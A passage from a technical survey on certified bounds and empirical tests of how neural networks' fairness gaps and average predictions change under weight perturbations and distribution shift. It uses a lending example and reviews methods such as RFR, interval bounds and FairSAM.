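$$\Delta_i \;\le\; (\|W_i\|+\|U_i\|)\,\Delta_{i-1} + \|U_i\|\,\|h_{i-1}\|, \qquad \Delta_0 = 0.$$

The length of $h_{i-1}$ is at most $\|x\|$ times the norms of the earlier layers. Suppose also that each $\|U_i\|$ is at most $\|W_i\|/d$. The first bracket is then at most $(1+1/d)\|W_i\|$, and over $d$ layers the factors of $1+1/d$ multiply to less than $e \approx 2.718$. Adding up the contributions of all the layers gives the perturbation lemma:

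$$|f_{\theta+\varepsilon}(x)-f_\theta(x)| \;\le\; e\,\|x\|\left(\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|\right)\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\|U_i\|}{\|W_i\|}.$$

This bound does not use a Taylor expansion. It holds for every record, so it also holds for a group's average prediction if $\|x\|$ is set to the length of the group's longest input. If the network ends in a logistic function, one can divide the bound by four, because the function's slope is at most 1/4.

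The bound's main weakness is the product of norms, which is 1,024 for ten layers of norm 2, although it doesn't grow with depth if the norms are close to 1. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) derives related worst-case bounds for a classifier's margin, with separate results for changes to one layer, several layers or all layers.

### Intervals

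*Interval bound propagation* uses the actual weights instead of their norms. It gives each weight a range, works out the range of every hidden unit, and continues to the output. Take a network with two hidden units,

$$f(x) = v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x+b_1) + v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x+b_2),$$

where $(v_1,w_1,b_1) = (0.1, 1, 2)$ and $(v_2,w_2,b_2) = (1, 1, -1.1)$. Half the group is at $x=1$ and half at $x=-1$. The second unit is off for both halves, so their scores are 0.3 and 0.1, and the average prediction is 0.2. Now let each of the six weights move by up to 0.1, which is an $L_\infty$ ball.

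At $x=1$, the input to the first unit lies between 2.8 and 3.2. The input to the second lies between −0.3 and 0.1, so its output lies between 0 and 0.1. The highest possible score is therefore $0.2 \times 3.2 + 1.1 \times 0.1 = 0.75$. At $x=-1$, the first unit's input is at most 1.2 and the second unit outputs 0, so the highest possible score is 0.24. The average can therefore rise by at most 0.295, to 0.495. The same calculation with the lowest possible scores gives a maximum fall of 0.2.

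| | Change in $F$ |
|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 0.210 |
| Exact worst-case change | 0.275 |
| Interval bound | 0.295 |
| Layer-by-layer inequality, with the actual norms | 0.79 |
| Perturbation lemma | 2.04 |

(For the last two rows, each bias counts as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1.)

The first-order estimate is too low mainly because of the second unit. All its slopes are zero while it is off, but raising $w_2$ and $b_2$ by 0.1 turns it on at $x=1$. The interval bound is slightly too high because it uses $w_1 = 1.1$ for one half of the group and $w_1 = 0.9$ for the other, and no single network has both values. For a single record, intervals give the exact range of this network's prediction because each weight enters the calculation only once.

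### Linear relaxation

Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, keep track of which weights cause each movement. They enclose every ReLU between two straight lines. If a unit's input $y$ can range from $l<0$ to $u>0$, then

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,y \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(y) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(y-l).$$

Substituting the lines layer by layer bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions of the weights in the layer that changes. Hölder's inequality then gives the maximum of the upper function over the ball. The first-order estimate applies the same dual-norm step to a tangent, but here the linear function lies above the output throughout the ball.

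Suppose only the first-layer weights of the two-unit network can move, again by up to 0.1. At $x=1$ the second unit's input ranges from −0.3 to 0.1, so its upper line is $0.25(w_2+b_2+0.3)$. Averaging over both halves of the group gives

$$F \;\le\; 0.1\,b_1 + 0.125\,(w_2+b_2+0.3).$$

The weight $w_1$ cancels. The maximum is 0.26, a rise of 0.06, which equals the exact worst-case change. The interval bound is 0.07, and the first-order estimate is 0.01.

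Weng and colleagues bound one image at a time, so their bounds don't include this cancellation between records. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) presents software that derives linear bounds for any calculation built from operations it supports, much as automatic differentiation derives gradients. A developer could therefore make a group's average prediction the output, and the software would add up each weight's coefficients across records before the dual-norm step.

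If several layers change at once, the network multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain hidden values, and these products need bounds too. Xu and colleagues bound the products above and below with linear functions, while Weng and colleagues switch to intervals. (Their printed lower bound has a plus sign where it needs a minus. For a hidden value of exactly 1, a weight of 1 and a radius of 0.1, it gives 1.1 instead of 0.9.) *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) extends the linear method to networks in which every weight and bias is an interval.

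### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Intervals discard the relationships between hidden units, and every further layer adds to the loss. Suppose each layer multiplies a pair of hidden values by

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & -0.8\\ 0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

and all the units stay on. This matrix only rotates the pair, so if each value starts with an uncertainty of ±0.01, no later value is uncertain by more than about ±0.014. Interval arithmetic adds the absolute values, $0.6 + 0.8$, and multiplies the uncertainty by 1.4 at every layer. After ten layers it gives ±0.29.

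Linear relaxation handles the rotation exactly, but it loses accuracy at every unit that could be either on or off. In the two-unit network, the upper line is 0.075 when the second unit's input is zero, although the unit's true output is 0. These gaps widen the ranges in the next layer, which makes the gaps there larger.

Weng and colleagues measured the effect in ten-layer networks. For handwritten digits, they could certify predictions against changes of up to 0.0083 per weight in the last layer, but only 0.000002 three layers earlier. For comparison, an attack that edits weights to make the network misclassify chosen images needed changes of up to 0.073 in the last layer and 0.042 in the earlier one. They interpret this pattern as evidence that earlier layers are more vulnerable, though they also mention that the bounds loosen. I think the loosening more likely explains most of the drop,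 because the certified change shrank by a factor of about 4,000 and the attack's by less than two.

A bound can also be useless for a model that was not trained with the bound in mind. Xu and colleagues tested a sentiment classifier with 84.9% accuracy against replacing a single word with a synonym, and could certify at most 0.6% of its test predictions. When they trained the classifier to minimize a certified bound, they could certify 79.0%, but its ordinary accuracy fell to 81.3%.

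That experiment changed the inputs, but Xu and colleagues also trained small image classifiers to minimize a guaranteed upper bound on the loss over an $L_2$ ball of weights. Accuracy on new images tended to improve, especially with very large batches, though they couldn't rule out that side effects of the objective caused the improvement. Replacing the loss with an average prediction would give a version of robust fairness regularization that penalizes a true upper bound.

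### Certified regions of weights

One can also fix the acceptable change and look for the weights that respect it. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) search for the largest region around a trained model in which every set of weights meets a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task, and later updates must stay inside that region. *SafeAdapt* (2026) does the same for reinforcement learning, using a box with a separate width for each weight. A lender could require each group's average prediction to stay within 0.02 of its current value and compute a box of weights that meets this requirement.

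The requirement refers to the original population, but a developer normally has only a sample of it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore add a margin for sampling error, so the guarantee holds with a stated probability. The margin doesn't cover a different population.

In one case, a change in the data does determine a region of weights. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) consider replacing up to $k$ training records and retraining the model. They track ranges for the weights through every training step to get a region that contains every model the altered data could produce. Deeper networks and longer training make this region larger than it needs to be, sometimes so large that the bound is useless. More importantly for the lender, these weights change because the model is retrained on the new records, whereas taking a finished model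 to New York changes only the applicants.

### Bounds from the distance between populations

A guarantee about data can start from how quickly the score changes with the input. Suppose that $|f(x)-f(x')| \le K\,d(x,x')$ for any two possible inputs, where $d$ is a distance between records. The smallest such $K$ is the model's *Lipschitz constant*. Pair source and target records by the optimal transport plan, and let $c_a$ be the average distance between the paired records in group $a$, which is the Wasserstein distance. Then

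$$|F_a^T-F_a^S| = |\mathbb{E}[f(t)-f(s)]| \;\le\; K\,\mathbb{E}[d(s,t)] = K\,c_a .$$

Adding the two groups' bounds to the source gap gives $D_T \le D_S + K(c_0+c_1)$. This upper bound holds for a shift of any size.

The crude lending model's score rises by 0.3 between $x=0$ and $x=1$, and 12% of applicants have to move a distance of 1. The bound is $0.3 \times 0.12 = 0.036$, which equals the actual change.

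The saturated model $\sigma(wx)$ is a harder test, because its weight gradient made it look most stable when it was least stable. The slope of its score never exceeds $w/4$, and moving 10% of the population from −1 to 1 gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.2. The bound is the product of the two, which is 0.05 for $w=1$ and 0.5 for $w=10$. The actual changes are 0.046 and 0.100, so the bound is loose for the second model but ranks the two correctly. However, the slope limit must hold at every input between the two clusters. Measuring the slope only at the data points would give a bound of 0.00009 for $w=10$, far below the actual change.

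For a deep ReLU network, the product of spectral norms in the perturbation lemma is also an upper limit on $K$. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) interprets this product as the network's sensitivity to its inputs. In the two-unit network, the limit is 1.42, while the steepest slope is 1.1, which occurs beyond $x = 1.1$. The slope between the two groups of records is only 0.1.

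The lender must still supply $c_0$, $c_1$ and a distance for measuring them. For instance, it has to decide how large a difference in income counts as much as a one-point difference in debt ratio.

### Fairness-transfer bounds

Chen and colleagues derive bounds for particular kinds of shift. In one of them, the target contains the same sorts of people as the source in different proportions. Let $\omega_a(x)$ be the frequency of input $x$ in group $a$ on the target divided by its frequency on the source. Since $\omega_a$ averages 1 on the source,

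$$F_a^T-F_a^S = \mathbb{E}_S[(\omega_a-1)f] = \mathrm{cov}_S(\omega_a,f),$$

and a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. The variance of a yes-or-no decision with approval rate $\beta_a$ is $\beta_a(1-\beta_a)$, so

$$D_T \;\le\; D_S + \sum_a\sqrt{\beta_a(1-\beta_a)\,\mathrm{Var}_S(\omega_a)} .$$

The formula also holds for scores between 0 and 1, with $\beta_a$ as the average score, because their variance can't be higher than that of a yes-or-no decision with the same average. For the lender, the square-root bound is 0.117, about three times the real change. Replacing $\beta_a(1-\beta_a)$ with the actual variance of the scores lowers the bound to exactly 0.036.

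Chen and colleagues apply this result to people who change their features to get past a threshold. In their model, features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and anyone within a distance $m_a$ below the threshold $\tau_a$ may try to reach it and is more likely to succeed the closer they are. Their printed bound on the growth of the gap adds $\tfrac23\tau_a(1-\tau_a)m_a$ for each group. This term appears to be missing a square root. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, one group has $m_a=0.3$, and the other can't change its features. The first group's approval rate rises from 50% to 65%, so the gap grows by 0.15, but the printed bound is only 0.05. With the square root, the bound is 0.22.

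Another of their bounds covers *label shift*, in which the share of people who repay changes, but those who repay look the same as before, and so do those who default. Let $\beta_a^+$ and $\beta_a^-$ be the approval rates for the two. If the share who repay changes by at most $B_a$, then for two groups

$$D_T \;\le\; D_S + \sum_a B_a\,|\beta_a^+-\beta_a^-| .$$

For example, if a lender approves 80% of those who repay and 30% of those who default, a change of 10 percentage points in a group's repayment rate moves its approval rate by 5 points. A more accurate model has a larger difference between those two approval rates, so its parity gap can grow more. If a lender approved people at random, label shift would not change its approval rates.

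They compared both bounds with census data on about 1.6 million people, using classifiers that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Between states, the features shifted far more than the outcomes, and the first bound was useful only for some decision thresholds. Between 2014 and 2018, the outcomes shifted more, and the label-shift bound was larger than the real change but within the same order of magnitude. The assumptions held only approximately, so the bounds were not guaranteed to hold here, but the results are evidence that they are useful in practice.

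Chen and colleagues also give a condition under which a first-order estimate is a true upper bound. The worst-case growth in the gap under a combined shift must never exceed the sum of the worst-case growths under the two smaller shifts that make it up. The same reasoning would apply to a weight ball. The lending model fails the condition because its worst-case change more than doubles, from 0.0225 to 0.0457, when the radius doubles.

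### Shifts with named parameters

A distance between distributions does not show what has changed. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022), the developer specifies which parts of the population may change and by how much. In the paper's medical example, doctors order a laboratory test more often for sick patients, and a model uses the order itself as a clue to disease. Another hospital may order tests more or less often. The paper represents this difference by adding a number $\delta$ to the log-odds that a test is ordered, or separate numbers for sick and healthy patients, while everything else about how the data arise stays fixed.

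In general, the developer chooses one or more conditional distributions from the *exponential family*, which includes bell curves and distributions for yes-or-no variables, and shifts their parameters by a vector $\delta$. The *parametric robustness set* contains every distribution with $\|\delta\|_2\le\lambda$. Without this limit, the worst case in the medical example would be a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

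Finding the exact worst case is hard in general. Thams and colleagues therefore expand the average loss to second order in $\delta$ and solve the resulting trust-region problem. They treat the loss as just another measured quantity, so the model's score can take its place, which turns the result into an estimate for $F$. For a simple shift in the log-odds of one feature $x$, the expansion is

$$F(\delta) \approx F(0) + \delta\,\mathrm{cov}(f,x) + \tfrac12\delta^2\,\mathrm{cov}\big(f,(x-\mathbb{E}x)^2\big).$$

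Both covariances come from source data. In the lending example, moving from 44% to 56% low-debt applicants takes $\delta \approx 0.482$, and the formula gives a rise of 0.0367 instead of 0.0360.

The set and the solution of the quadratic problem are exact, but the quadratic is an approximation, and in practice its coefficients are estimated from a sample. Thams and colleagues prove a limit on the error of the expansion, which is about 0.0021 for the lender, so 0.0388 would be a guaranteed bound if the covariances were exact. But the limit depends on covariances in the *shifted* populations, and their method reports the quadratic maximum without adding this limit.

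They tested the quadratic method on artificial images of faces, with a classifier that predicts gender. The shift had 31 parameters, such as the log-odds that an older woman is bald, and $\lambda$ was 2. Across 100 simulations, the shifts it found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, while the method predicted 86.3%. Searching with a reweighted sample instead found milder shifts, which lowered accuracy to 88.9% on average, but predicted 82.1%. The quadratic method's prediction was pessimistic here, but it isn't guaranteed to be. They also warn that the result can be misleadingly optimistic if the developer leaves out an important kind of change.

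### Fairness as stability

Taturyan and colleagues define fairness as stability under shifts. One version requires that similar people get similar scores, which they show is equivalent to a limit on the Lipschitz constant. $K$ is a valid constant exactly when, for every $r$, moving any record by at most $r$ changes its score by at most $Kr$. A lender who enforces this kind of individual fairness therefore also gets the Wasserstein bound.

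Their version for groups changes only the groups' shares of the population. If $\pi$ is the share of group 1, the overall average is

$$F_0 + \pi\,(F_1-F_0),$$

so the parity gap is the largest change in the overall average as $\pi$ goes from 0 to 1. They also treat $\pi$ as random and limit the variance of this average, which equals the squared gap times the variance of $\pi$. For the earlier model with approval rates of 80% and 40%, and every $\pi$ equally likely, the overall rate has a standard deviation of about 11.5 percentage points.

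The guarantee holds for every mix of the two groups, so the lender doesn't have to predict the mix. But it assumes that New York's applicants don't differ from Louisiana's within each group, which makes $\Delta_0$ and $\Delta_1$ zero. If they do differ, the guarantee doesn't apply.

### What a developer has to supply

| Guarantee | Needed in advance |
|---|---|
| Perturbation lemma, intervals, linear relaxation | Radius of the weight ball |
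| Wasserstein bound | A distance between records, a limit on each group's shift, and $K$ |
| Chen and colleagues, changed proportions | A limit on the variance of $\omega_a$, and no target records of a kind missing from the source |
| Chen and colleagues, label shift | A limit on the change in each group's outcomes |
| Thams and colleagues | Which conditional distributions can shift, in what form, and by how much |
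| Taturyan and colleagues, group shares | Fixed distributions within each group |

All the limits on data shifts are guesses unless the lender has evidence from New York. Even a rigorous guarantee over weights gives no protection there unless $\rho$ is at least the required radius.

Except in special cases, such as a uniform rise in incomes of at most 5%, the lender needs an upper limit on the real change $|\Delta|$ to choose $\rho$. That limit is already the bound the lender wants. For example, if the limit comes from the Wasserstein bound, a ball large enough to guarantee coverage has a worst-case change of at least $K c_a$, so searching the ball can't give a tighter bound than $K c_a$.

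## Tests of the method on fairness under shift

A penalty can improve a model even when the bound behind it fails, so RFR may still help in practice. Jiang and colleagues tested this by training their three-layer networks on three sets of US census records. Adult covers 45,222 people from 1994, and ACS-Income and ACS-Employment come from the more recent American Community Survey. The networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 in Adult and ACS-Income, and whether a person has a job in ACS-Employment. The two groups are women and men.

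They compared RFR with four other ways of training the same network:

- The *plain network* has no fairness term.
- The *parity penalty* adds only the source gap to the loss.
- *Adversarial debiasing* trains a second network to guess a person's gender from the prediction, and trains the first to prevent this.
- *Fair consistency regularization* penalizes inconsistent predictions and balances that penalty across groups.

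The parity penalty is the most useful comparison because it is RFR without the weight perturbation. All results are averages over five runs, and the gaps are differences in the rate of positive predictions, in percentage points.

### Synthetic shifts

To create a shift, Jiang and colleagues found the combination of features along which people differ most (the first principal component). They drew the target sample from a bell curve centred on that component's average, and the source sample from a narrower curve with a different centre. The source curve is half as wide as the target's at the mildest setting and a sixth as wide at the strongest.

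The parity gaps on Adult's target data, with accuracy in brackets, were:

| | Mildest shift | Strongest shift |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 15.11 (82.09%) | 15.23 (82.07%) |
| Fair consistency | 9.98 (79.06%) | 10.00 (79.03%) |
| Parity penalty | 3.79 (80.60%) | 3.72 (80.62%) |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.83 (78.80%) | 1.28 (78.97%) |
| RFR | 0.44 (78.84%) | 1.75 (80.15%) |

Under the mildest shift, RFR has about half the gap of adversarial debiasing at the same accuracy. It also has the smallest *equal opportunity* gap, at 0.12 points against 0.79 for adversarial debiasing. This gap is the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions among people who earn more than $50,000.

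Strengthening the shift hardly changed the results for the first three methods. The plain network's gap rose by only 0.12 points, and the gap under the parity penalty fell slightly. So the stronger settings may not have been much harder, even though the source curve was much narrower. Jiang and colleagues sampled without replacement, which can weaken a shift if the samples make up much of the dataset. The results don't include the matching source gaps, so it isn't clear how much of any target gap the shift caused.

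RFR's gap grew from 0.44 to 1.75, but its accuracy also rose by 1.3 points. Jiang and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the Taylor expansion, but another possible cause is that the trained model ended up at a different point on the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. At the strongest shift, RFR's result still looks better than the parity penalty's, because its gap is less than half as large and its accuracy is only about half a point lower.

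The ACS results are less favourable to RFR. On ACS-Income with the mildest shift, RFR had a smaller gap than the parity penalty (1.84 against 2.28) but lower accuracy (74.15% against 77.77%). With the strongest shift, the parity penalty was better on both measures, with a gap of 1.60 and 78.19% accuracy, against 1.80 and 74.22% for RFR. On ACS-Employment, RFR's gap was smaller by 0.15 points at the mildest shift and larger by 0.04 at the strongest. At the strongest shift, RFR did not have the smallest parity gap on any of the three datasets.

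Accuracy matters here because a model can close any parity gap by predicting "no" for everyone. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so such a model would be about 75% accurate, not far below RFR's 78.84%. Jiang and colleagues' result tables omit the share of positive predictions, which would show how far RFR moved toward predicting "no" for everyone. That share would also help to show whether the experiments used the printed training gradient, which lowers scores as a side effect.

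### Real shifts

For more realistic tests, Jiang and colleagues trained on 2016 records and tested on 2018 records, then trained on Michigan and tested on California. They also ran a version without shift, mixing years and states and splitting the records at random. The ACS-Income results were:

| | No shift | 2016 to 2018 | Michigan to California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 3.82 (78.61%) | 3.26 (77.75%) | 5.22 (75.62%) |
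| Parity penalty | 2.66 (77.82%) | 2.09 (77.74%) | 2.88 (75.52%) |
| Adversarial debiasing | 2.13 (75.85%) | 2.41 (75.94%) | 1.04 (73.38%) |
| RFR | 1.88 (77.57%) | 1.36 (77.49%) | 1.35 (74.63%) |

From 2016 to 2018, RFR's gap was 35% smaller than the parity penalty's, and it lost only a quarter of a point of accuracy. Its high accuracy makes it unlikely that the model was predicting "no" for nearly everyone. In California, adversarial debiasing had a smaller gap than RFR but was 1.25 points less accurate. The two gaps differ by 0.31, which is less than the reported spread of either across runs (0.58 for adversarial debiasing and 0.39 for RFR).

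RFR's gap was 0.73 points below the parity penalty's after the shift from 2016 to 2018, but it was already 0.78 points below without any shift (first column), so the advantage over time may have little to do with robustness. Between states the advantage was 1.53 points, about twice as large, which is better evidence that RFR helps with shift. The comparison with the no-shift result isn't exact, because that experiment used a different mixture of records.

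The results for employment were different. Without shift, RFR's gap was slightly larger than the parity penalty's (1.09 against 1.05). With the shift from 2016 to 2018, it was smaller (0.61 against 0.77). In California the two gaps were almost equal (0.44 and 0.42), but RFR was 3.5 points more accurate. Jiang and colleagues also found that RFR had the best trade-off on the target data in these experiments, but not always on the source data. This would be expected if the perturbation helps specifically with shift.

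### What the penalty and the radius contributed

When Jiang and colleagues removed the source-gap term, the target gap didn't fall much even with a large weight $\lambda$ on the worst-case terms. This agrees with the parity inequality. With the source-gap term included, raising $\lambda$ lowered both the gap and the accuracy, and the gap fell faster than the accuracy up to about $\lambda = 5$.

They also varied the radius $\rho$ and found that a larger radius didn't necessarily make the model fairer. Results on ACS-Income were more sensitive to the radius than those on ACS-Employment. They suggest two reasons: real shifts don't match the worst-case weight change, and the first-order formula only approximates that change.

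The form of the penalty also makes it hard to learn about coverage from this experiment. Each group's penalty is $\lambda\rho\|g_a\|_q$ to first order, so doubling the radius $\rho$ has the same effect on training as doubling the weight $\lambda$. A radius may therefore give good results because it makes the penalty suitably strong, even if it is too small to cover the shift.

The experiments don't measure whether $\rho$ covered the real change in average prediction. Jiang and colleagues had the target data, so they could have compared each group's average score on the source and the target, then checked whether the worst-case change was at least as large as the actual one. This would take only a few averages per trained model. The target gap can't replace this check, because it counts decisions instead of averaging scores and can stay small when both groups' averages move together.

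### An independent comparison on graphs

*Graph Fairness Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2024), from a different research group, proposes a method called FatraGNN and uses RFR as one of the baselines. The datasets link records of people into graphs, and each model trains on one graph and makes predictions on others. In the Bail dataset, the models predict whether defendants get bail, and the protected attribute is race. In Credit, they predict credit risk, and the protected attribute is age. Each has four test graphs, made from separate communities of similar people. Pokec, from a Slovak social network, has one test graph from another part of the country.

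The parity gaps below are averages over the test graphs, with average accuracy in brackets. A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a standard model for linked data. Sharpness-aware gradient matching (SAGM) is a method related to SAM, designed to keep accuracy high on unfamiliar data.

| | Bail | Credit | Pokec |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 7.2 (70.2%) | 7.9 (73.3%) | 7.4 (54.8%) |
| SAGM | 6.6 (70.5%) | 5.3 (73.9%) | 5.7 (58.8%) |
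| RFR | 3.1 (69.4%) | 3.1 (73.4%) | 4.6 (57.4%) |
| FatraGNN | 2.2 (72.3%) | 0.8 (74.6%) | 1.3 (62.0%) |

RFR had a smaller gap than GCN and SAGM on all nine test graphs, usually with similar or slightly lower accuracy. FatraGNN did better on average, but RFR had the smallest gap on one of the Bail graphs.

The paper also ranks the methods by a score that adds two measures of predictive performance and subtracts two fairness gaps. It places RFR fourth of ten on Bail, fourth of eight on Pokec and fifth of ten on Credit. The Bail rank appears to be a mistake, because applying the formula to the published results puts RFR second. On Pokec and Credit, however, some fairness methods that do not account for shift rank above RFR.

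These results are stronger evidence for RFR as a whole than for weight perturbation. RFR penalizes the source gap and SAGM has no fairness term, so RFR would probably have a smaller gap even without the perturbation. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with the parity penalty alone, which would separate the effect of the penalty from that of the perturbation.

### Perturbing the gap between groups

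Ezeakunne and colleagues applied a variant of the method to four detectors of faked face images. Xception and EfficientNet-B4 are standard image networks, while DAG-FDD and PG-FDD already had fairness built into their training. The researchers divided people into six groups by gender and skin tone and fine-tuned each detector for 15 passes through a sample of the training images.

Their method looks for a different worst case. Where RFR finds a separate weight change for each group, Ezeakunne and colleagues find one for all groups, the one that most widens the gap between the highest and lowest group averages. If these groups have gradients $g_{\text{high}}$ and $g_{\text{low}}$, the change is

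$$\varepsilon = \rho\,\frac{g_{\text{high}} - g_{\text{low}}}{\|g_{\text{high}} - g_{\text{low}}\|_2}.$$

With the earlier gradients $(0.3, -0.4)$ and $(0.3, -0.3)$ and $\rho = 0.1$, RFR's change for the first group is $(0.06, -0.08)$, which raises the two groups' averages by 0.050 and 0.042. If the first group has the higher average, the change that most widens the gap is $(0, -0.1)$, which raises the averages by only 0.040 and 0.030. This change leaves the first weight unchanged because that weight affects both averages equally.

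To first order, the new method by Ezeakunne and colleagues penalizes the source gap plus $\rho\|g_{\text{high}} - g_{\text{low}}\|_2$. For two groups, RFR penalizes the source gap plus $\rho(\|g_{\text{high}}\|_2 + \|g_{\text{low}}\|_2)$, which is never smaller. The new method's penalty is less cautious because it assumes that one weight change represents the shift for both groups. The updates also differ, because the new method computes the classification loss at the perturbed weights, as SAM does, while RFR computes it at the original weights.

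They measured unfairness in errors instead of parity. For each detector they found the spread between the best and worst groups in the share of fakes caught, and the same spread in the share of real images wrongly flagged. The larger of the two spreads, in percentage points, is the *intersectional error disparity*:

| | Before | Parity objective | Real images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 10.51 | 5.63 | 3.01 |
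| EfficientNet-B4 | 17.59 | 13.75 | 11.88 |
| DAG-FDD | 12.18 | 3.10 | 3.32 |
| PG-FDD | 9.58 | 14.55 | 4.13 |

With the parity objective, the disparity fell for three detectors and rose by about half for PG-FDD. A second version, shown in the last column, computes the group averages over real images only and improved all four. Each fine-tuned result in the table is from a single run. Over three runs of the second version, PG-FDD's disparity fell by an average of 41%, compared with 57% in the run shown.

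Applying the penalty only to real images keeps it from conflicting with accuracy. Suppose 80% of one group's images and 60% of another's are fake. A perfect detector then has a parity gap of 20 points, and closing that gap would require misclassifying some images. On real images alone, a perfect detector gives both groups the same low score. But this version of the penalty no longer targets the parity gap that RFR is meant to bound. For Xception, after a further step that adjusts each group's decision threshold, the gap in positive predictions between age groups rose from 10.91 to 14.31 points.

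Why did PG-FDD get worse? Ezeakunne and colleagues don't know, though they suspect that its existing fairness training interferes with the new objective. According to *Preserving Fairness Generalization in Deepfake Detection* (2024), which introduced the detector, its training already used SAM on a loss that included a fairness term. (The paper gives the perturbation as $\gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)$ for an $L_2$ ball of radius $\gamma$. That is the $L_\infty$ solution, and with $n$ weights it can be $\sqrt n$ times too long for the $L_2$ ball.)

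PG-FDD also trained on batches of 16 images instead of 64, an average of fewer than three per group, which makes the estimated gap very noisy. But the version that uses only real images had the same batch size and averaged over even fewer images, and its results were stable. With the parity objective, PG-FDD's disparity swung between about 3% and 55% during training and hadn't settled by the end. The instability is therefore a clearer result than the final figure of 14.55, which depends on when training stopped.

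The study has other limits as evidence about weight perturbation. The version with only real images also gave rare groups more weight in the classification loss, so the choice of images may not explain the whole difference between the last two columns. The figures before fine-tuning are published benchmark results, while the researchers chose a new decision threshold for the fine-tuned detectors. They compared their method with adjusting the thresholds alone, but not with the same fine-tuning at $\rho = 0$. All four detectors got better at telling real images from fakes under both objectives, so the extra training alone may have reduced the disparity. The training and test images come from the same benchmark, so the study doesn't test fairness under a deliberate shift.

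### Perturbing the loss instead

*FairSAM* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does test fairness under a shift, but it perturbs the model's weights to raise the training loss, as SAM does, instead of a group's average prediction. The method weights the training records so that each group has the same total weight, whatever its size, and gives more weight to records whose loss is sensitive to the perturbation. Dai, Ji and colleagues trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on pictures with added snow, noise or blur. They measured unfairness as the difference in how much accuracy two groups lose when the pictures are corrupted.

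In one experiment, the classifier recognized big noses in celebrity photographs, and the groups were younger and older people. The difference between the groups in lost accuracy was 7.5 percentage points with ordinary training, 5.8 with SAM and 1.0 with FairSAM. Overall accuracy on snowy pictures was about 79% or 80% with all three methods.

The improvement came partly from the younger group losing more accuracy. With SAM, snow lowered accuracy by 0.9 points for younger people and 6.7 points for older people. With FairSAM, the drops were 4.0 and 5.0 points. Switching from SAM to FairSAM raised accuracy on snowy pictures from 63.8% to 69.8% for older people but lowered it from 85.0% to 81.8% for younger people.

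Groups that lose equal amounts of accuracy can also remain far apart. On FairFace, a dataset of faces with roughly balanced groups, FairSAM reduced the difference in lost accuracy from 2.1 points under SAM to 0.7. But the two groups' accuracies on the noisy pictures still differed by 11.7 points, more than under any other method in that test, because they were already 12.4 points apart on clean pictures. The difference in lost accuracy leaves out this initial gap, much as RFR's worst-case terms do when the source gap isn't added to them.

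Plain SAM also had a smaller difference in lost accuracy than ordinary training in all six main comparisons. On chest X-rays, it reduced the difference from 15.4 points to 0.6, and FairSAM reduced it to 0.5. So perturbing the loss can even out the effects of corruption without any information about groups, although these experiments don't measure parity.

Dai and colleagues tried radii from 0.01 to 0.10 on FairFace and, like Jiang and colleagues, found no consistent benefit from a larger radius. The average difference in lost accuracy was lowest at 0.05. Radii of 0.08 and above reduced accuracy on clean images without making the losses more equal. But the results varied a lot between runs. The average difference was 0.7 ± 0.5 points at a radius of 0.05 and 1.1 ± 2.8 points at 0.02. Dai and colleagues leave the spreads out of their main comparisons because they were "usually below 0.1%". The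 spreads in the radius experiment were much larger, which is a reason for caution about the smaller differences between methods.

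## Whether sensitivity to weights predicts behaviour under shift

Weight perturbation could be useful without a guaranteed radius if it ranked models correctly. The hypothesis is that if a model's outputs or losses change little when its weights change, they will also change little when the data shift. The saturated classifier is a counterexample, but the hypothesis might hold for most models that people train.

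Nearly all the evidence concerns the training loss. Researchers compare its sharpness, or how much it rises within a small ball around the model's weights, with the model's errors on new data. But errors and average predictions can change independently. If a shift makes a lender wrongly approve an extra 5% of applicants and wrongly refuse another 5%, accuracy falls by 10 points and the approval rate stays the same. A correlation between sharpness and error is therefore only indirect evidence about $F$. The theorems, and the ways these comparisons go wrong, apply to $F$ more directly.

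### Theorems that link flatness to shift

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, divide the space of possible records into $K$ cells. Let $\epsilon$ be the most that the loss can differ between two records in the same cell. Let $d$ add up, over all cells, the absolute difference between the cell's share of the source sample and its share of the target sample. If the loss never exceeds $M$ and each sample has $n$ records, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

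$$L_T \;\le\; \hat L_S + M d + 2\epsilon + 3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat L_S$ is the average loss on the training data and $L_T$ is the average loss on the target population.

The proof works for any bounded quantity, so the model's score can replace the loss. In the lending example, the natural cells are $x=0$ and $x=1$. Everyone in a cell gets the same score, so $\epsilon$ is zero, and $d$ is 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24. The whole shift is in $d$, which doesn't depend on the weights. The last term can also be very large. In one of the paper's experiments, with 500 training records and 1,000 cells, it is about $5M$ for $\delta = 0.05$, five times the highest possible loss.

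A second theorem bounds $\epsilon$ in terms of sharpness. It covers networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training changes only the output weights. It also makes the strong assumption that the training record with the highest loss in each cell lies close to a point where the loss is at its minimum for that cell. Near a minimum, the loss changes only with the square of the distance, so the bound needs no first-order term.

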